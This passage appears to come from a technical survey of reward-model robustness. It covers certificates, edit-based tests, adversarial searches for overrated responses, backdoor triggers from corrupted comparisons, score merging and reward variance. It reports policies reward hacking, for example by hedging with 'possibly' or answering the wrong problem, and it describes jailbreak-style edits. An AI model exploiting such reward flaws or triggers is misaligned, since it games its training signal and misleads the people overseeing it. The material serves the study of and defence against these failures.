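There is little direct evidence about the Lipschitz constants of reward models. Castin and colleagues measured attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers, and Delattre and colleagues analyze smoothing for classifiers, but none of them measured a reward model. For a model with public weights, computing the gradient at each response would take little compute. A developer could compare two models by dividing each gradient's length by that model's typical margin, but this would not correct for any difference in the scale of the models' embeddings.

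A more serious difficulty is that a small ball around a response's embeddings may contain no other text. Suppose the embeddings of any two tokens are at least 0.5 apart. Replacing one token then moves the input by at least 0.5, so a certified radius of 0.198 covers only the original response and points that correspond to no text. Such a certificate can protect against small numerical disturbances to the embeddings, but not against a typo or a synonym.

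A ball large enough to contain paraphrases can also contain responses with a different meaning. If a paraphrase replaces 30 tokens and each replacement is a distance of 1 from the original token, the paraphrase is √30, or about 5.5, from the original response. A ball of that radius also contains a response that only changes "safe" to "dangerous", if those two embeddings are about 1 apart. If a paraphrase adds or removes tokens, its embedding has a different number of dimensions from the original's, so the distance between them is undefined without a rule for matching tokens.

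Brau and colleagues describe a certificate by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance in edits. It bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. One run of the model is then enough to certify that its classification stays the same under any change of up to a certain number of edits. The certificate covers real texts of different lengths, unlike a ball of embeddings.

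The certified distance also covers edits that should change the result, such as inserting "not" into "you can take this with alcohol". If the original sentence is correct, a certificate that the reward model still prefers the edited sentence to another answer shows that the model has a defect. A full paraphrase, however, may need dozens of edits and fall outside the certified distance.

Neither kind of certificate bounds the effect of different training data or lower numerical precision, and changes to the reward model's weights need a separate certificate. A large gradient shows that some change to the embeddings would move the score a lot. Showing that a change of wording would do the same requires a further step, such as using the gradient to guide a search for paraphrases.

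## Tests that edit the text a reward model scores

The most direct way to find out whether rewording a text changes its score is to reword it and score it again. This test requires no gradients or embedding distances, but the tester must know in advance how the edit should affect the correct score.

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. Their 28 transformations of its prompts and responses fall into three groups:

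- **Controlled edits** follow fixed templates. They add spaces around punctuation, append a random web address or an empty phrase, or encode the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet.
- **Naturalistic edits** imitate ordinary noise. They include typos, a deleted word, machine paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back to text.
- **Domain edits** apply to code, mathematics or safety. They rename the variables in a program, swap the format of two final answers, or wrap a dangerous request in a jailbreak, a text meant to get harmful answers out of a model.

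The researchers tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Seven output a score and have between 3 billion and about 30 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that choose the better response. Accuracy fell substantially across models and kinds of edit, and some of the harsher edits pushed it below 50%, worse than guessing. Large models were no more robust than small ones.

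In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy had come from recognizing the format. The edits also changed the ranking of the seven models that output a score. The one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

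Some edits barely affected accuracy but still changed the scores themselves a lot, which could make reinforcement learning less stable.

### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data contain human ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and a machine paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

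(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. The researchers set α to 10 and compared the result with a standard model trained without paraphrases. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after the edits, averaged over all transformations.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard model | Model trained on paraphrases |
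|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop became smaller in every part, and on Chat Hard it roughly halved. Only about half of that reduction came from higher accuracy on edited text, and the rest came from lower accuracy on the original text. On Safety, the new model was less accurate both before and after the edits, which the researchers attribute to a lack of safety examples in the training data. They also argue that accuracy on the original text partly reflects overfitting to the benchmark, so losing some of it may do little harm.

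Most of the improvement was on edits that were not in the training data. On Reasoning, the average drop from the other edits shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop from paraphrases grew from 4.9 to 5.5. Perhaps some paraphrases of code and mathematics introduce mistakes, in which case a good reward model should change its ranking.

The new model also selected better responses. The researchers used it for best-of-64 selection, either to choose the final output or to produce training data for another model. An LLM judge preferred the results to those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Controlling for length did not change the overall result.

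### Measuring confidence instead of reversals

Counting ranking reversals misses many changes. An edit can lower the predicted probability that the better response wins from 95% to 55%, shrinking the margin from 2.9 to 0.2, without changing the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an edit systematically lowers this probability, which the paper calls confidence.

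For each pair of responses, they subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it. Using the same pair twice removes the effect of some pairs being harder than others. From the N differences they calculate

effect size = mean / standard deviation, and t = effect size × √N.

The effect size measures how large the fall is relative to its variation between pairs, and t measures how strong the evidence for the fall is. A permutation test converts t into a p-value. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore gives the differences random signs B times, recalculates t each time, and counts the number of times, c, that the result is at least as large as the original t. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

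For example, if confidence falls on all ten pairs in a set, only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs gives a t that large. The p-value is then about 0.001, even if no preference has reversed. The test does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and in these data they often were not.

A reward model fails if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a tolerance the user chooses. Testing ten edits at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports.

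An audit of 26 reward models on chat responses used ten edits. Five changed the prompt, for example with typos or an irrelevant link, and five changed the responses, for example with synonyms, Markdown formatting or a translation. Confidence fell significantly under at least one edit in 22 models, and under both prompt edits and response edits in 15. (The paper's table shows 15, but its text gives 21.) Translation lowered confidence in 22 models and synonyms in 20, while extra spaces around punctuation did so in only three. Models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

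A model can be unstable even when the effect size is near zero. Suppose its confidence is 60% on every pair, and an edit raises it by 30 points on half of them and lowers it by 30 on the rest. Half of the preferences reverse, but the effect size is zero. Also, only a fall in confidence counts as a failure in this test, so one model passed even though reformatting the responses made it considerably more confident, with an effect size of −0.49.

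Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They chose five reward models with small falls in confidence and five with large ones. With each, they trained one policy on ordinary prompts and another on a mixture with edited prompts and restyled responses, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The larger the reward model's fall in confidence, the less often the policy trained on the mixture won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen such a correlation. The experiment compares two training environments, so it does not show whether reward hacking occurred.

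### Searching for an edit that reverses a preference

The edits in these two studies were the same for every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) asks instead whether any harmless edit can reverse a given preference. Let h be the quality that people would assign, y₁ the better response and y₂ the worse one. An edit turns the prompt and responses into x̃, ỹ₁ and ỹ₂. It counts as meaning-preserving if the responses keep their substance and people would still rank them the same way:

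h(x, y₁) > h(x, y₂) and h(x̃, ỹ₁) > h(x̃, ỹ₂).

The reward model r is unstable on the pair if at least one such edit exists for which

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) but r(x̃, ỹ₁) < r(x̃, ỹ₂).

The researchers searched for three kinds of edit:

- **Guided paraphrases.** The gradient of the margin identifies the five most influential tokens in each response, and GPT-4o rewords the text there. This repeats for up to 15 rounds, or until the preference reverses.
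- **Added phrases.** The procedure appends a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one. It tries up to five such combinations and stops at the first reversal.
- **Backdoor triggers.** A particular word in the prompt reverses the preferences of a model that someone has deliberately trained on corrupted comparisons.

They tested four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only pairs that the model had originally ranked correctly. On comparisons of harmless and harmful responses, guided paraphrases reversed 31% to 53% of these preferences, and added phrases reversed 27% to 76%. On pairs of true and false answers, guided paraphrases reversed 28% to 64%, and added phrases reversed 24% to 99%. The trigger reversed 93% and 97% of the corrupted model's preferences on the two data sets.

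The rates for true and false answers are harder to interpret because three of the models originally ranked most pairs incorrectly. The model with the 99% reversal rate was right on only 14% of pairs. Its correct preferences may have had small margins, which would make them easy to reverse.

### Detecting and repairing the reversals

A reward model's hidden state, the vector it computes for a token at some layer, usually mixes many features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this vector as a longer one in which most entries are zero. It computes

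z = ReLU(Wh + b),

where h is here the hidden state, and then reconstructs h from z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z. The hope is that each nonzero entry then stands for one recognizable feature. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses 16,384 features and averages each of them over the tokens of a response.

The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish pairs with reversed preferences from unedited pairs, using the differences between the two responses' features. On the harmlessness data, it detected preferences reversed by paraphrasing with 92% to 95% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached only 51% to 56% when it used the averaged hidden states directly.

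The classifier may partly be recognizing GPT-4o's style, since only the edited pairs contain GPT-4o's paraphrases. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy on one reward model fell from 95% to 73%. Testing the classifier on paraphrases that did not reverse the preference would show how much it detects instability rather than just editing.

The paper then tries two repairs that don't retrain the reward model. *Feature steering* finds the 200 features that increase most in edited responses and sets them to almost zero. *Residual correction* calculates a number from all the features and adds it to the final score. It is trained to restore the right order on edited pairs while leaving the scores of unedited responses nearly unchanged.

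On the harmlessness data, residual correction restored 81% to 100% of the preferences reversed by added phrases, but only 21% to 65% of those reversed by paraphrases. Steering restored 95% of the preferences reversed by the trigger, compared with 21% for residual correction. For paraphrases, steering worked about as well with random features as with selected ones. On the one model where the researchers compared them, suppressing the 200 selected features restored 35.4% of preferences, and suppressing 200 random ones restored 34.8%.

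Both repairs also cause new errors. Steering lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, from 83% to about 60%. Residual correction hardly affected accuracy there. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, it restored 20.5% of the preferences that paraphrases had reversed but also reversed 6.2% of the correct preferences on unedited text. In a mix of these two kinds of pairs, it would fix more preferences than it breaks only if paraphrases had reversed the preference in more than about 23% of the pairs.

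### Training a policy to find overrated responses

A search for overrated responses does not have to start from an existing response. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to write responses that one reward model overrates, then use these responses to improve the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a second reward model to indicate which high scores are probably mistakes. With r₁ as the score from the target model and r₂ as the score from the second model, the policy receives the reward

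r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − C otherwise.

T is the average score that the target model gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The policy therefore has to reach an above-average score first, and then gains most by making the second model's score as low as possible. The weight λ is usually greater than 1. In one experiment, weighting the two scores equally lowered the success rate from 93% to 16%.

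The researchers attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred one response and the evaluator preferred the other. The table shows the success rates according to human evaluators, who rated 50 examples per method without knowing which method had produced them. For comparison, it also shows the rates for responses edited with synonyms and for responses from a policy trained on the reward model for three times the usual number of steps.

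| Reward model | Synonym edits | Prolonged training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each model overrated a different kind of poor response, and responses that one model overrated were seldom overrated by the others. Generative reward models have also given positive verdicts to near-empty answers.

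To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, in which an ordinary response is labeled better than an overrated one. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. They tested this repair on reward models of 8 billion parameters, not on the three larger models they had attacked.

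Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In a simulation where a larger reward model's scores served as the true reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

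Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the overrated responses were too similar to each other. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate. Disagreement between the models is informative mainly when it is large. In the simulation, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with true reward for responses from the search, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Penalizing disagreement during normal training may therefore add mostly noise.

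### Failures found one token at a time

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for failures with REFORM, a method that generates new versions of both responses in a comparison. A failure is a new version of the better response that scores below the original worse one, or a new version of the worse response that scores above the original better one.

To find a good response that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, REFORM takes this model's most likely next tokens and uses the reward model to score the unfinished response with each one added. It then picks a token that gives a low score, with an adjustment intended to keep the text fluent. (As printed, the formula would favor unlikely tokens unless the adjustment's weight is negative.) To find a bad response that the reward model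 overrates, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that give high scores.

REFORM found underrated good responses more often than random edits or a method that prompts a language model to change chosen attributes of the text. Both of those methods largely failed at this task. They did find overrated bad responses, and REFORM had no clear advantage in finding those.

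For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang generate new versions of only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs with the largest margins. A new version counts as a failure only if it moves the score by more than the margin, so failures on these pairs are large errors. The researchers add the failures to the data with the correct labels and train the reward model again.

The researchers tested the new reward models on responses with extra length, repeated phrases, misspellings or capitalized words. On average, accuracy fell less than before, except with capitalization. On unedited text, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or three and nine fewer correct preferences out of 512, respectively. Policies trained with the new reward models produced slightly less harmful responses, according to Gemini. The researchers do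 not claim that the models are robust to every kind of edit, and suggest that guaranteeing this would require methods that work on a model's internal vectors.

### Whether the edits preserve meaning

All these results depend on knowing which response is better after the edit. Some edits preserve meaning by construction. Renaming the variables in a program does not change what it computes, and adding a random web address after a question does not change the question. Paraphrases, synonyms and translations can change the meaning, and so can change which response is better.

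Wu and colleagues checked their machine-made edits by hand only on a small scale, and found them reasonable. Zang and colleagues describe their restyled responses as equivalent in meaning, but elsewhere write that synonyms and translation, the two edits that produced the most failures in their audit, alter the "semantic core" of a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* relies on instructions to GPT-4o to keep the meaning and reports no human check. One of its paraphrases answers a person who feels better when drunk with a sentence beginning "Wow", a change of tone that could reasonably lower the score. The added phrases raise a similar problem, because a response that ends by warning that it may be harmful is arguably worse.

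In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment with synonym edits, the measured success rate depended heavily on the evaluator. The attack on the Skywork reward model succeeded 20% of the time when humans evaluated the responses, 56% when the language model DeepSeek-R1 did, and 2% when Llama 405B did. The researchers had selected the edits that raised the reward model's score most, so the differences probably reflect how often each evaluator rated the edited response as worse.

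A few edits that mistakenly change which response is better matter little if accuracy falls by 20 points, but they could explain much of a 5-point fall. Suppose an edit reverses a model's preference on 10% of pairs, and changes which response is better on 4% of pairs. If the model reversed its preference on all of that 4%, it is wrong on 6% of pairs. If it reversed on none of them, it is wrong on 14%, because it also failed to reverse when it should have.

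Searching for the worst case makes this problem larger. If a paraphrase lowers the quality of the better response, even a perfect reward model may reverse its preference, and the search then records a success and stops. If 2% of paraphrases were invalid in this way and the 15 rounds were independent, the search would find at least one invalid paraphrase for 26% of pairs. Guided paraphrases therefore need more checking than random ones.

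Edits to mathematical steps are easier to check. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests reward models that score each step of a solution, and it includes a pipeline to validate its rewritten steps. In one example, the original step wrongly concludes from 8x = 12 that x = 3, and the longer version keeps the mistake, as a valid edit should. A rewrite that corrected the step would deserve a higher score, and a test that expected no change would wrongly count that higher score as a failure.

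### Why accuracy after editing is not a Lipschitz constant

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, ranking accuracy after an edit does not measure how far the score moved or how large the edit was. Suppose a typo changes a margin from 0.01 to −0.01 in one model and from 4 to 1 in another. Only the first model's preference reverses, although the second model's margin moves 150 times as far. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would multiply its Lipschitz constant by 10 without changing its accuracy on any edit.

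Accuracy also doesn't show reversals that cancel out. A model can be right on 70% of pairs both before and after an edit even if the edit reverses its preference on 60% of them, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The largest measured change in score per edited character would be a lower bound on the model's Lipschitz constant.

High accuracy before editing does not imply stability either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In one test, rewording the instruction flipped some general-purpose models' verdicts between failure and success on more than half of the robot's attempts. Models trained specifically as reward models were more stable. Some models were accurate on average but changed their verdicts, while others were stable but consistently gave the wrong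 level of reward.

### Average edits and the worst ones

The average score change over a set of edits understates the errors that optimization can find, because optimization favors overrated responses. If 999 edits each raise a score by 0.01 and one raises it by 3, the average increase is about 0.013, but a search that tries all of them will choose the one that adds 3. Benchmark edits also start from existing responses, while a policy can write new ones without having to preserve the meaning of an original.

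Bukharin and colleagues' human evaluations show this difference on the same reward models. The synonym edits succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, even though they were selected from 100 attempts per response, while Adv-RM succeeded 79% to 100% of the time. But Adv-RM may overstate the danger in an ordinary training run, because its policy is rewarded for responses that a second reward model rates poorly. The policies trained without that second model, for three times the usual number of steps, succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. Many of these policies' responses in the simulation were still good, with minor flaws such as excessive formatting.

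## Reward models that separate equally good answers

A useful reward model's scores have to reflect differences in quality and no other differences. A model that gave every response the same score would pass any test in which an edit should leave the score unchanged, but it could not train a policy. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that when all the scores in a group are equal, standard GRPO implementations set the advantages to zero, so the scores produce no update.

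Most benchmarks test only whether a reward model scores the better response higher, because they assume that one response is always better. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that many prompts have several equally good answers. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives such answers different scores, and they propose merging scores that are probably equivalent.

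### Discriminative ability and specificity

Suppose that each response a to a prompt has a true quality u(a), which is a whole number, so equally good responses have the same u. For a tolerance ε of zero or more,

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b)), and

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)).

Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the share of equal pairs whose scores differ by no more than the tolerance. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a discriminative ability of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

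The prompt in the paper's example asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Six of the eight candidate answers are correct, because the tournament has both singles and doubles titles. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scores the correct answers 0.084, 0.074, 0.048, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.031, and the wrong ones 0.035 and 0.031. Scores within 0.008 of each other count as tied. The correct answer wins in 7 of the 12 pairs that match a correct answer with a wrong one, so the discriminative ability is 58.3%. Of the 16 pairs of equally good answers (15 with two correct answers and one with two wrong answers), only 3 are tied, so the specificity is about 19%.

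For Skywork V1, another open reward model, the paper reports a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% at a tolerance of 3. The scores printed in the paper, however, allow at most 3 ties in 16 pairs, or 19%. Skywork V1 scores Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scores −18.8, higher than Farah.

### Why one tolerance cannot fix the raw score

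Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the score is r = s·u + d + η, where u is the response's quality level, s is the gap in score between neighboring levels, d is a constant, and η is an error that always lies between −s/2 and s/2. The better of two responses always scores higher, so the discriminative ability at ε = 0 is 100%. But two equally good responses almost never get the same score, so the specificity is 0%.

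A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. We can calculate by how much if we measure scores in units of s and assume the errors are independent and uniformly distributed. The difference t between two errors then has a triangular density, 1 − |t|, for t between −1 and 1.

For responses one quality level apart, the score difference is 1 + t. It fails to exceed ε when t is at most ε − 1, and that corner of the triangle has an area of ε²/2. For equally good responses, the difference is just t, and its size exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)². For ε between 0 and 1, therefore,

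discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2, and specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4. It reaches its maximum of 5/6 at ε = 2/3, where its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero. At that point, discriminative ability is 7/9 and specificity is 8/9.

If there are only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them does better. It gives every good response a reward of 1 and every bad one a reward of 0, so both measures are 100%.

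The limit of 5/6 applies when the errors fill the whole gap between levels. If they stayed between −s/4 and s/4, the raw score with a tolerance of s/2 would also reach 100% on both measures. The threshold must also fall between quality levels. If it runs through the middle of one, two equally good responses get different rewards half the time, and the reward variance within that level triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

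With normally distributed errors, no threshold is perfect, but Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint still gives a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity than the raw score does at any tolerance below one gap. For example, if the gap is twice the standard deviation of the errors, the midpoint gives a discriminative ability of 71% and a specificity of 73%, compared with 59% and 77% for the raw score at its best tolerance.

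However, the average of the two measures is a crude summary, because a constant score gets 50%, the same as a raw score that ranks every unequal pair correctly but never produces a tie.

### Merging scores with dropout

Developers do not know where the quality levels lie, and the levels may differ between prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate them separately for each group of responses, in four steps:

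1. They run the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, here with a probability of 2%. The standard deviation of the four scores is σᵢ for response i.
2. For each pair of responses, they treat the scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen distance Δ. If m is the difference between the two scores and v = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), this probability is Φ((Δ − m)/v) − Φ((−Δ − m)/v).
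3. They merge responses into clusters, but only if this probability is above a cut-off p* for every pair in the cluster.
4. They rank the clusters by average score and use a cluster's rank as the reward for all its responses.

For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8, so two scores can share a cluster only if the probability that they differ by less than 10 points is at least 80%. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, two scores 6 points apart meet this threshold, with a probability of 83%, but two scores 8 points apart don't, with a probability of 68%. The researchers chose these settings using 13 handwritten prompts. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it makes GRPO training take about 15% longer.

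Dropout estimates how uncertain a score is, not whether two answers are equally good. Two answers whose scores are more than Δ apart never share a cluster, because the probability is below 50% whatever the standard deviations. The answers "Djokovic" and "Farah", whose scores are 18 points apart, would therefore keep different rewards, while "Farah" could share a cluster with "Sock", whose score is half a point away. Merging can remove small errors, but not a large and consistent preference for one correct answer.

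Using between 3 and 12 dropout runs made almost no difference. (In that comparison, the specificity of Skywork V1 with four runs is 43.6%, but the main results give 52.5%. The paper does not explain the difference.)

### Questions with many correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts called Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. Ties accounts for a sixth of the benchmark's overall score. The standard Ties score depends 60% on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and 40% on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Correct answers can therefore have quite different scores without penalty, as long as that gap is larger still.

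Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to these prompts, treating all correct answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They put each prompt's scores on a common scale and set the tolerance to 0.10. The table shows the results before and after merging.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
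| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

For all four models, the average of the two measures rose but the standard score fell. The results differ because a single wrong answer in the same cluster as a correct one makes the model fail the whole prompt under the standard score's main criterion, but affects only a few pairs in the pairwise measures. For GRM, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 83% to 35%. After merging, the two Skywork models still separated about half of the pairs of equally good answers.

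Simpler methods did worse on the average. Using the mean of four dropout runs, without merging, did not raise any model's specificity by more than chance could explain, and it lowered GRM's considerably. Splitting each group at its median score raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%.

LLM judges are less likely than reward models to separate equally good answers when they grade from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that these judges often give several answers the same grade, so their scores are already partly discrete.

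### A harmless preference that becomes harmful

Separating equally good answers does no harm in best-of-N selection if the errors stay within the assumed limits, because the highest-scoring response is still one of the best. It can do harm in training, because it may be easier for a policy to increase the scoring error than to improve its answers. Suppose hedged wording raises every score by 0.6 of the gap between wrong and correct answers, but a policy that hedges is correct only 40% of the time instead of 80%. Its average score still rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the gap. With a correctly placed threshold, hedging adds no reward, and the average reward falls by 0.4.

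Viswanathan and colleagues created a similar situation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one reward model on data in which 80% of the comparisons reward following an instruction correctly. In the other 20%, both responses are correct or both are wrong, and the comparison rewards hedging words such as "possibly". They trained a second reward model on a 90–10 mixture.

With the 80–20 mixture, a policy trained on the raw scores first became more accurate, then hedged more and more while its accuracy declined. When answering a riddle, it began adding "possibly" to nearly every statement. Merging the scores limited the hedging and preserved accuracy. With the 90–10 mixture, the raw scores caused a smaller decline in accuracy. Clipping extreme scores worked well with that mixture, but accuracy collapsed when it was used with the 80–20 mixture.

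This is the most direct evidence that oversensitivity can cause reward hacking, because the researchers themselves put the unwanted preference into the data. It does not show how often ordinary reward models have preferences this strong.

### Training with merged scores

In the third test, the researchers used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from instruction-following and mathematics data and half from ordinary chats. They used two values of β, with three runs for each setting, and tested the resulting policies on IFEval (precise instructions), GSM8K (elementary school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

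Merging improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant declines in the other 14. The table shows the model's average accuracy on MATH after training with raw and merged scores. Its accuracy before this training was 47.2%.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw → merged | β = 0.05, raw → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
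| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

Merging helped most where training on the raw scores did serious damage. With ArmoRM, it prevented much of the collapse, but the policy was still worse than before training. With Skywork V2 and β = 0.05, accuracy fell by 18 points. The paper does not count this as a decline because the standard deviation across the three runs was 28 points. In one of those runs, the policy learned to answer the example problems in its prompt instead of the actual question. The same failure occurred with raw scores, so merging may not have caused it, but three runs are too few to rule out merging as the cause.

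The experiment also does not isolate specificity as the cause, because replacing scores with ranks has other effects. It limits the influence of extreme scores. It also gives a zero update to any group whose responses all share one cluster, whereas GRPO would magnify their small score differences. All the training runs used one base model and one algorithm.

### Sensitivity at the cluster boundaries

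Merging answers into clusters gives every answer in a cluster the same reward, but the reward jumps at the boundary between clusters. Its local Lipschitz constant is therefore zero inside a cluster and unbounded at the boundary. Remedies based on smoothness avoid these jumps, but they do not give equally good answers exactly the same reward.

For example, suppose three responses score 0, 5.9 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the settings are those for Skywork. The first two share a cluster, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 2. If the middle score rises to 6.1, that response joins the highest one, and the rewards become 1, 2 and 2. The middle response's advantage in GRPO rises from −0.71 to +0.71, a change about 50 times as large as with the raw scores, where it would go from −0.014 to +0.014. Because the clusters depend on the whole group, rewording one response can also change the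 reward of another.

How often reward models separate equally good answers depends on whether responses fall into separate quality levels. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences, so the number of levels is finite. This is plausible for factual questions but less so for essays. A reader may see no difference between drafts A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer C to A. Such drafts do not form classes of equal quality, so any boundary between them is arbitrary.

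*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows for ties when fitting the comparisons instead of afterwards. It replaces the logistic function with a curve learned from the data. The curve never falls but may have flat parts, so the model can predict a 50–50 result for two responses with different scores, for example when there are too few comparisons to rank them.

### How much the scores need to vary

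Merging scores usually reduces their variance, and too little variance slows training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is taken over the initial policy's responses to each prompt and averaged over prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance depends on the distances between them.

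They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models scaled to the same range. One ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Five others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and a broader accuracy measure. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on imperfect reward models than when it was trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

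Viswanathan and colleagues reply that reward variance helps the policy when it comes from differences between good and bad responses, but misleads it when it comes from differences between equally good ones. In their uniform-error model, with two equally common quality levels, the difference in quality contributes 1/4 to the variance and the errors contribute 1/12. The ideal threshold removes only the errors' contribution, so the total variance falls by a quarter without losing useful information. If all the responses in a group are equally good, all the variance is error and the policy should not be updated.

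This distinction also qualifies the argument in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) that higher variance within a group is a richer training signal, because oversensitivity would raise the variance too. Even the experiment by Razin and colleagues may include some of this unwanted variance, because it used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, and ArmoRM separated about 65% of the equal pairs in Ties.

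The training algorithm also affects how much low variance matters. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so a smaller spread of scores directly shrinks its updates. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that merging can still slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches. They did not measure how much of the variance in their training runs came from quality and how much from error. Doing so would require prompts whose equally good answers are known.

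## Repeated-measurement studies of LLM judges

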